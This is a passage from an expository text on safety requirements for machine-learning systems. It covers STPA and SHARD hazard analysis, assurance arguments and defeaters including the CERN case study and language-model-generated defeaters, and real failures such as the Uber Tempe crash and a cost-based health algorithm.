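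*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* by Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describes SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The table applies SHARD's five guide words to the detector's report that a person has crossed the line.

| Guide word | Deviation | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The report never comes | The detector misses a person |
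| Commission | The report comes when there is no reason for it | The arm stops for nobody and throws its crate |
| Early | The report comes too soon | The arm keeps stopping for people who are only passing, so workers switch the detector off |
| Late | The report comes too late | A scooter rider is already close to the arm |
| Value | The report contains wrong information | The detector puts the person on the wrong side of the arm |

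In SHARD, "late" can mean late for a deadline or late relative to other events. The report about the scooter rider meets its 0.2-second deadline, so an analyst who considered only deadlines would miss the problem.

### STPA in the warehouse

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Accidents can happen because parts break, but also because working parts interact badly. Analysts therefore ask when each command that a person or machine gives would be dangerous.

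Analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that somebody wants to avoid, such as an injured worker. Then they list the hazards that could lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules for writing these. "The arm moves while a person is within its reach" qualifies as a hazard. "The detector misses a person" does not, because it is a cause inside one component, and neither does "There is a scooter in the bay", because it describes the environment. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a system constraint, which here is that the arm must not move while a person is within its reach. They can add a second constraint for when the first one fails, for example that the arm must limit its force if it touches someone.

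Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows which people and components control which others, and what feedback the controlling ones receive. In the warehouse, a controller sends the arm commands to move or stop. The detector gives the controller feedback about where people are, and a shift supervisor can switch the whole system on or off.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to stop the arm, the results might look like this:

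| How the command becomes unsafe | What happens in the warehouse | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The arm keeps moving after a person crosses the line | A limit on missed people |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The arm stops abruptly and throws its crate | A limit on false alarms, or a gentler stop |
| The controller gives it too early or too late | The arm is still moving when a scooter rider reaches it | A line farther out, or a speed limit in the bay |
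| The controller ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | The arm starts again while a person is still within reach | A rule for when the arm may restart |

The thrown crate does not match the hazard the analysts started with, because the arm can throw a crate without being near anyone. They would have to add a new hazard, such as the arm losing its grip on a crate, and check the other commands against it.

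The last row, unlike the scooters and crates, reveals a missing requirement. The detector's requirement concerns people who cross the line, but no requirement covers what happens after the arm has stopped.

In the final step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. Suppose a worker crosses the line, the arm stops, and the worker spends 30 seconds beside it untangling a strap. The camera takes ten images a second, and the controller lets the arm move as soon as one image appears to show an empty area. If the detector misses a person in one image out of a thousand, independently each time, the probability that it misses the worker at least once in 300 images is:

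1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A detector that exactly meets its required recall of 99.9% would therefore allow the arm to restart beside the worker in about one such visit in four. With the 99.95% recall it achieved in testing, the detector would allow this in about one visit in seven.

The team could make the controller wait for five seconds of empty images. This would help with scattered misses, but not with a kneeling worker whom the detector has learned to treat as background and misses every time. So the analysts might write two requirements:

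- After a stop, the arm stays still until someone outside the line has checked the area and pressed a restart button.
- The detector finds people anywhere inside the line, whatever their posture, including people whom the arm partly hides.

All 20,000 test images show a person at the line, so more accuracy tests would not have led the team to either requirement. The team could have raised recall to 99.99% without learning anything about people beside the arm.

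The restart button is a new command, so the analysts have to ask the same questions about it. For example, someone could press it while a colleague is behind a stack of crates.

### Hazard analysis of learned systems

Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A single neural network flies it, so there are no separate modules whose commands analysts could list. The researchers divided the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and looked for unsafe behaviour in each phase. During obstacle avoidance, for instance, the drone could swerve when there was no obstacle and fail to recover.

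In calm air with one tree in the way, the drone reached its target in all 20 test runs, for a success rate of 100%. But it violated the constraint that it stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. The success rate concealed this because a near miss counts as a success. With a cluster of three trees, the rate fell to 90%. Wind made a bigger difference:

| Wind speed | Success rate with one tree |
|---|---|
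| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The paper concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions similar to those it was trained in and in winds up to 4.5 m/s. This seems too generous, since the drone violated its separation constraint in calm air. Also, even with 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, and left the results for later work.

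It is also unclear how much of this required STPA. The 0.25 m limit was among the initial operating requirements, and an ordinary robustness test could have included wind. The analysis did give a reason to measure separation as well as success.

The mammography study has clearer examples of new requirements. Some patients can't hold the position needed for a breast X-ray, and staff can't support them during the exposure because of the radiation. Stefanakos and colleagues are developing a robot that supports the patient with two arms and estimates posture from thermal sensors. They began with 19 requirements, including one that the robot help the patient reach and hold the required posture to within 5 mm.

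Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts applied the SHARD guide words to each step of the examination. In addition, the team used STPA to look for unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, such as approving a posture before the patient has settled or moving before the robot has let go. They tightened all 19 requirements and added eight. Two of the new ones concern posture detection:

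- After the patient changes posture, the system must wait for a minimum period before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray.
- The system must show clearly when a detected posture is still provisional.

A posture detector could be accurate to the millimetre on patients who sit still and satisfy neither requirement, because the requirements address errors that arise when the patient is still moving or when a radiographer takes a provisional result as final. But the waiting requirement does not state how long to wait, so the team has to derive a number.

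Stefanakos and colleagues credit SHARD alone with three of the eight additions, STPA alone with three, and both with two. The equal counts don't show that the techniques are equally good, because the team used them for different tasks and applied STPA only to human errors. The study also has no list of what the same experts would have written without either technique, and it analyzes a planned procedure, not one in clinical use.

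A medical recommender can endanger a patient by abruptly raising or lowering a drug dose, even though the new dose may suit the patient's current state. In 2021, Jia and colleagues used a hazard analysis of a model that recommends sepsis treatment to derive a safety constraint on abrupt dose changes, and they retrained the model accordingly. A test that scores each recommendation separately could miss this hazard because it ignores the previous dose.

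### An experiment with three techniques

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in an experiment with 21 students, most of them on a master's programme. They divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group applied all three techniques, using a different system for each: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. For each task, a group had two hours of training and then two hours to write a list of software safety requirements, which gave nine lists in total.

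| Technique | Average recall | Average share of requirement types found | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 |

Requirement types include missing inputs and wrong outputs. The differences in recall were statistically significant. The STPA groups took longest, using nearly all of the two hours, and might have found more with extra time. Relative to the time spent, STPA's advantage over FMEA in recall falls to about 10%.

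Here "recall" means the number of requirements found with one technique divided by the number found with all three combined. Nobody had a complete list of the requirements each system needed, so a hazard that all three groups overlooked would not lower any group's recall.

The three averages also add up to exactly 1. This would happen if no two groups found the same requirement for the same system, which seems unlikely for something as simple as a train door. It would also happen if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement again each time a group found it. In that case, a technique's recall is its share of all the entries, and a group could raise it by splitting one requirement into two. The techniques rank in the same order on the figures for requirement types, which are less vulnerable to this.

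The experiment suggests that beginners write longer and more varied lists with STPA. It doesn't measure how many of the requirements would have prevented an accident, and none of the systems had a learned component. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also cite a comparison on aircraft wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that the aviation industry's usual process had missed. Leveson helped make that comparison, so independent replications would be valuable.

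### Help from language models

STPA can involve a lot of writing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* by Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 80 unsafe control actions, and each of those has four types of loss scenario, which makes 320 scenarios. Researchers have therefore tried using language models for some of the work.

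In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. One was that the system "recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which the researchers say they would not have anticipated without systematic analysis.

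Turning a long list of hazards into requirements takes further work. That entry combines damage to nature with danger to hikers, and each would need its own requirement. To illustrate the method, Hong and colleagues chose three of the 50 hazards for further work, which concerned poor personalisation, a missing monitoring dashboard and users' inability to withdraw consent. A real team that made the same choice would have found a hazard that could injure hikers and written no requirement for it.

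Hong and colleagues don't compare their results with an analysis by people alone. They warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that those without safety training may analyze hazards superficially. They want people to judge which hazards matter and to think beyond the model's suggestions.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with losses and hazards, and people familiar with STPA rated the quality of its output.

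| Generated item | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

These results are better than those of two earlier studies the paper cites, in which at most about half of the output was correct. But the example comes from a public handbook, so the model may have seen it in training. The input also included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios referred to one of these, including one scenario about a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although a satellite scenario is of little use to someone designing wheel brakes. Excluding the 22 leaves 27 useful scenarios, though some of those excluded may also apply to aircraft.

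GPT-4o is well behind the models of 2026, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the ratings cover only what the model wrote, so a model that listed 50 familiar hazards could get a perfect score while missing the one that matters. This is a particular risk with language models because they learn from existing text, where common hazards appear more often than unusual ones.

In the warehouse, a model might well suggest scooters or forklifts, since many warehouses have them. That would be useful if it led an engineer to ask the night shift about them. The model would be much less likely to suggest that the cleaning crew's grey overalls make them hard to detect, unless someone had given it a description of what the crew wears.

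Researchers have also begun to analyse more general systems in this way. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to the most advanced AI systems and found that it can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss.

### What a list of hazards depends on

No hazard analysis can prove that its list is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method and warn that even systematic tests may miss rare cases. A team may stop finding new hazards either because it has found them all or because it has run out of ideas.

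The results also depend on how the analysts describe the system. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that a SHARD analysis loses much of its value if the finished system differs from the design. Suppose a technician in the warehouse can move the arm from a handheld panel that bypasses the detector. If the control structure leaves out the panel, the analysts will not ask when its commands would be dangerous.

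Even with a complete diagram, a team that believes everyone walks could fill in the "too late" row with "the detector takes longer than 0.2 seconds" without considering people who don't walk. The analysts therefore need to work with people who know the setting, as the mammography team did with radiographers.

Hazard analysis is a search, which distinguishes it from a maturity score or an assurance argument. A maturity scale can require it, for example by withholding level 3 until a team has completed an STPA with staff from every shift. An assurance argument can omit it, as AMLAS allows by assuming that the system's requirements are correct, or include it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses HAZOP and fault trees within an assurance case to derive numerical requirements for learned components.

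Anyone comparing maturity scales with arguments therefore needs to know what hazard analysis each team did. Suppose one warehouse team writes an argument after a thorough STPA, while another assigns a maturity level without any hazard analysis. If only the first team finds the restart problem, the difference is more likely due to the STPA than to the argument.

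## Looking for reasons an assurance argument is wrong

Engineers can search an assurance argument for reasons its conclusion might be false, much as hazard analysts search a system for ways it could hurt someone. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, compare defeaters to hazards and want teams to search for them systematically and record what they find.

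Suppose a delivery drone can fly safely in winds of up to 12 m/s. A learned model forecasts the average wind speed for each flight, and the drone may take off if the forecast is 11 m/s or less. The ML safety requirement is that the forecast be within 1 m/s of the true average on 99.9% of flights. In a test on 10,000 past flights, the model achieves 99.95%. The engineers conclude that the drone will almost never meet a wind above its limit. A colleague could challenge this in several ways:

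| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Unless the forecast is hours old when the drone takes off |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | But none of the test flights passed between tall buildings |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | Unless gusts are much stronger than the average wind |

The names come from eliminative argumentation, a method in which engineers build an argument by raising doubts and trying to eliminate each one with further claims and evidence. Any doubt they cannot eliminate stays in the diagram as a residual risk. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises the rules of the notation, including that a defeater starts with "unless" or "but". Engineers can also add defeaters to GSN diagrams.

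### Doubts that change the requirement

The doubt about tall buildings concerns the evidence. The team can record winds between tall buildings, test the model on them and retrain it if it does badly, all without changing the requirement.

The doubt about gusts would remain even if the model forecast average wind speed perfectly. Suppose gusts reach 1.5 times the average. On a day with an average of 10 m/s, the model correctly forecasts 10 m/s, the drone takes off, and a gust of 15 m/s hits it. The team therefore needs a new requirement that the model forecast the strongest gust of each flight to within 1 m/s on 99.9% of flights. The drone may then take off only if the forecast gust is 11 m/s or less. The team also needs new training data, because the old labels record only averages.

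The engineers could instead keep the model and lower the take-off threshold. If gusts never exceed 1.5 times the average, an average of 8 m/s is safe, and allowing 1 m/s for forecast error gives a threshold of 7 m/s. The lower threshold would ground the drone on many days, and the factor of 1.5 would be another assumption to check.

To address the doubt about old forecasts, the team also needs a new requirement that limits how old a forecast can be at take-off. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters can therefore both expose a fault in the requirements, so the team can't decide what to do from the type of defeater alone. The team learns more by asking whether the doubt would remain if the component met its requirement perfectly.

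Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to notice that evidence has little to do with a claim. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure they describe, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

K = (P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c is its negation. K is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the drone's engineers think the test result would have a 0.95 probability if the model forecast average winds well and 0.05 if it did not. Then K is 0.9 for the claim that the model forecasts average winds well. But the result would be equally likely whether or not gusts above 12 m/s hit the drone, so K is 0 for the claim that such gusts never hit it.

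Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" and "low" to numbers. In their example, engineers had thoroughly checked a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct, against an earlier version of a system. The requirements had since changed slightly, so the old checks were worthless as evidence about the new requirements. But the question helps only if engineers ask it about the right claim. If they claim only that the forecasts are accurate, they will get 0.9 and have no reason to think about gusts.

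### Seven categories of defeater

A team could also work through a list of common doubts. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) compiled one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, using six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They found seven categories of doubt.

| Category | An example for a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The argument treats 100 successful flights as proof of safety |
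| Context | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Validity of evidence | The training data for a wind model omit local winds around tall buildings |
| Requirements | The diagnostics are not designed to check the communications system |
| Structure | The drone has no backup transmitter |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

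The requirements category covers requirements that are missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent. The evidence category covers training data, inadequate metrics, poor testing and data drift, which is a change in conditions over time.

This division can be misleading for a learned component, because the metric and the dataset are part of what specifies the component. The taxonomy gives an example of an inadequate metric, a maximum safe wind speed that ignores the drone's age. If the limit is 12 m/s but an old drone can withstand only 9 m/s, the limit is wrong, and further tests on new drones will not correct it. A team that classifies this problem as a doubt about evidence may collect more evidence instead of correcting the limit.

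Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give an example of how a doubt about evidence can lead to a new requirement. They used 46 papers to draw up 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, then turned the criteria into a template. It has headings for what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. One completed card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would be more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone switched back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it.

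The card classifies this as a defeater about the validity of evidence, but the response is to restrict how close to the sun the camera may point, which is a new requirement on the camera mount. The template has no field for requirements that need to change, and adding one would make such cases easier to spot. Gohar and colleagues note that a defeater can trigger a new safety requirement, and they expect the card to help when the person who must write the requirement did not raise the original doubt. They have tried the cards on two case studies and left tests with other users for later.

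The taxonomy's developers warn that fixed categories could discourage people from thinking of new doubts. Some published defeaters are also too vague to act on, amounting to "unless it doesn't work". For the drone, "unless the wind is dangerous" would be true but would not lead anyone to measure gusts.

### The Large Hadron Collider study

The most detailed test of eliminative argumentation comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its Large Hadron Collider sends beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27 km ring at close to the speed of light. A single beam has about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can badly damage the machine. A protection system, which does not use machine learning, has about 4,000 monitors to detect stray particles and must divert the beams into a graphite block within 400 microseconds of a failure.

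In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built an argument that this system protects the collider from stray beams. Three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student spent 91.9 working days on it, using public documents. The argument had 506 nodes, including 105 defeaters and only one assumption.

One claim was that part of the system would pass on a shutdown signal in under 100 microseconds. The team added the doubt, or defeater, "unless the signal loop is damaged", and eliminated it by showing that a damaged loop carries no signal, which triggers a shutdown. Another claim was that the equipment receiving the diverted beam could absorb it safely. This holds only if the beam has its normal density, which the equipment does not control. The team eliminated the doubt about density by pointing to the monitors, which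 another team member had covered in a separate branch. All six of the team's links between branches involved a defeater, so looking for doubts helped engineers notice where one part of the system relied on another.

The team then sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts checked the results and edited the argument.

| How the public documents dealt with the defeater | Team's count | Count after CERN's review |
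|---|---|---|
| They left the risk unmitigated | 9 | 7 |
| They did not explore the hazard scenario | 6 | 3 |
| They addressed it without giving details | 24 | 14 |
| They described it, but the mitigation was not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
| They described both it and its mitigation precisely | 13 | 23 |
| The doubt was not a significant risk | 3 | 1 |

After the review, the public documents still left ten defeaters unaddressed, and the experts confirmed that all ten were relevant. Seven were unmitigated risks and three were unexplored hazard scenarios. The paper does not give the number that needed a new or corrected requirement, so the three scenarios are the closest it has to a count of missing hazards.

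The experts added one new defeater, about the monitors mishandling the beam's energy. They also turned three claims into defeaters and restored two defeaters that the team had dismissed. Viger and colleagues report a precision of 1, because the experts accepted all 102 defeaters that the team considered relevant. They report a recall of 102/108, or 0.94, because the experts' changes added six defeaters to the total.

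These figures are less impressive than they look. Most of the 102 defeaters were already in CERN's documents in some form. As in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment, the recall doesn't count anything that everyone missed. The experts also started from a finished argument, which may have made it harder to think of what it left out.

CERN's engineers may also have known about doubts that do not appear in public documents. The study does not show that any of the ten doubts surprised them or led CERN to change the collider. The argument covered only stray beams, although the protection system also guards against a second main hazard, the sudden loss of superconductivity in the magnets. The team was therefore looking for doubts about a hazard that someone else had already identified.

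The people involved were not neutral either. Critical Systems Labs specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the protection system for CERN between 2009 and 2012, which helped the team. Three of the paper's authors work at CERN. The study didn't compare the argument with other methods, so a hazard analysis by the same people might have found the same ten doubts in fewer than 91.9 days. Still, the study provides reasonable evidence that outsiders who look for doubts can find real gaps in the documents of a mature system.

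### What practitioners report

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, mainly cars, aircraft and defence equipment. All 19 used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One said that searching for defeaters had revealed about 25 problems, about 12 of them difficult to fix, in a product that already had several safety cases.

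The result is striking because the earlier safety cases had missed the problems. But it is one person's recollection, and the interview does not make clear which problems were wrong requirements and which were weak evidence. The interviewers recruited people through their own professional networks, and Diemert also co-wrote the CERN study.

The participants generally found defeaters useful but had some practical difficulties with them. Nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas a team doing a failure modes and effects analysis can stop once it has been through every component. Teams also disagreed about whether to leave a defeater in the argument after eliminating it. Leaving it in records useful work, but an outsider may take it as a sign that something is wrong.

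Thirteen participants said extra work discourages people from checking how far they can trust an argument. Seven mentioned safety culture, because a check can produce unwelcome findings that take even more work to fix. Teams under pressure to release a product are therefore likely to skip these checks or end them early.

### Generating defeaters with language models

Language models could reduce the effort of this search. Gohar, Lutz and Hunter (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked it for defeaters, without giving it any documents about the system. They used 61 claims from the CERN argument and six from an argument about a drone's battery. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters for these claims. For both systems, the model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. Overall, it missed 17 of the 123.

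Some of the defeaters GPT-3.5 missed depended on specialist knowledge. It also had trouble with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim at CERN was that the equipment would trigger a shutdown only if it lost a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere could be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal and looked for other problems instead. This is a serious weakness when looking for faults in requirements, because those faults often rest on unstated assumptions.

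The model also generated five plausible new defeaters for the battery argument. In one, the drone uses extra power because it keeps dodging interference, such as attacks by birds, which the researchers say happen quite often. Other defeaters were repetitive or far-fetched. The researchers themselves judged which defeaters were reasonable.

Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Its answers averaged 1.40 on a scale from 1 (fully correct) to 5 (incorrect). This shows that the model could answer questions about the notation accurately, but the test didn't involve finding defeaters in a real argument.

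Viger and colleagues also describe a later experiment with six arguments from Critical Systems Labs, including the one for CERN. Engineers found the generated defeaters helpful and considered a wider range of doubts with them. The researchers think language models are safer for raising doubts than for writing arguments, because a made-up doubt wastes the time of whoever dismisses it, while made-up evidence may lead people to trust an unsafe system.

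The models of 2026 are several generations newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo and would probably miss fewer defeaters. But, as in hazard analysis, even a much better model could not use local facts that nobody had given it, such as the 9 m/s limit of the team's old drones.

### Confirmation bias and its remedies

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias and that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

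The standard example is a British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but missed it. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. Assuming that the drone is safe because it has completed 100 flights is the same mistake on a smaller scale.

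Recording defeaters does not remove this bias if the people who want approval also choose the doubts. Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to express confidence as the fraction of defeaters eliminated. If the drone team had eliminated two of its three doubts, it could add and eliminate seven easy ones, such as "unless the battery is missing", and go from two out of three to nine out of ten without doing anything about gusts. Gohar and colleagues call this kind of selection "defeater hacking" and acknowledge that their cards do not prevent it.

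Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework sets a stricter standard. A team may accept an argument only if the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts may remain if the team has examined and deliberately accepted them.

The framework also calls for each step of an argument to be deductive where possible, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. An argument that covers a list of hazards therefore needs a claim that the list is complete, as in SACE. If the team has no evidence for such a claim, the claim stays in the diagram without support, where reviewers can see it.

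Independent review is the most familiar remedy, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias. But they point out that reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the drone team would have trained its model on average winds, so if a reviewer mentioned gusts, fixing the problem would require new data and a new model, and would delay the project.

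Another remedy is a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. A separate team can write it, starting from the claims in the original argument and looking for ways to refute them. The second team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the drone, the team could search the weather records for the windiest day on which the system would have allowed a flight, and find out how strong the gusts were. But a fully independent team might raise doubts that have little to do with the real design. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed counter-cases in 2020 but had not yet evaluated how well they work.

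## Real failures traced to the requirement

Some of the oldest evidence on requirement faults comes from spacecraft. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She counted 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, where "safety-related" means that an error could have had significant or catastrophic effects. These errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed to work, or because developers misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system.

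Programmers had probably removed many simple coding mistakes before integration began, which would make requirement faults a larger share of the 209 errors than of all the mistakes in the software. Testers found these faults, probably because integration tests combine parts whose developers may have made different assumptions.

Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, later examined changes that engineers made to the software requirements of seven spacecraft because something had gone wrong in flight. Most of these changes added a new requirement, to handle a rare event or to compensate for hardware that had failed or was too limited, and few corrected a wrong one. The missing requirements were faults too, although nobody could have predicted every hardware failure.

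Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, states that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that used software. The aviation industry's software guidelines, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby notes that the guidelines do not cover faulty system requirements, so a developer can satisfy all 71 objectives and still implement a faulty requirement.

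None of these systems had learned components, so the figures don't measure how often requirement faults occur in machine learning. They do suggest that requirement faults make up a large part of the danger that remains after careful verification. For learned components, the public evidence is mainly individual cases.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking at her phone.

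The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had done. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
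| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each reclassification therefore erased the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways across the road.

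The software assigned no explicit goal to people who cross away from crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at 20 m/s, so it could have stopped in time by braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s². The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and increases in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed at least about 42 m to stop. At 2.6 seconds, it was about 48 m away, which left roughly 0.3 seconds for the software to recognise the danger. By 1.5 seconds, it was too close to stop within those limits.

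The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in any emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking beyond those limits. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

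The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The NTSB didn't classify the design as a requirement fault, so calling it one is an interpretation.

The classifier failed too, since a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. If it had classified her correctly throughout, the car might have predicted her path. But the path predictor worked well only if the classifier kept the same label for an object, and no real classifier always does. The waiting period relied on the operator always watching. Both are false assumptions about the rest of the system, one of the five kinds of requirement fault. The rule on when to brake hard also left out a requirement to reduce the force of a crash that the car could no longer avoid.

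Uber's repairs support this reading. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. That is Uber's estimate for the crash it redesigned the software to prevent, so it doesn't show how the new version would handle other pedestrians.

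### Cost as a substitute for illness

A second case, involving a health care algorithm, makes it easier to separate the requirement from the model. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described the algorithm in *Science* in 2019. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as more time with nurses. At the hospital the researchers studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

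The programme was for patients who needed more care, but the developers trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores near the automatic cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the model gave them lower scores.

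Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training new models on the same patients. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the algorithm's developer on a label that combined health and cost. The new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

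The fault is in the label, which measures cost instead of need. A perfect predictor of cost would have had the same problem, so more data or a better learning algorithm could not have solved it. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is also an imperfect measure of need. It gives little information about how severe the conditions are, and it can miss undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor.

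Whether cost was the wrong target also depends on the programme's purpose. An insurer that wanted only to reduce spending could reasonably look for expensive patients, but the requirement was wrong if the programme was meant to help the sickest patients.

### Driverless cars and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its red lights or stop arm. From the autumn of 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly passed such buses. The case is useful because the incidents seem to have had more than one cause.

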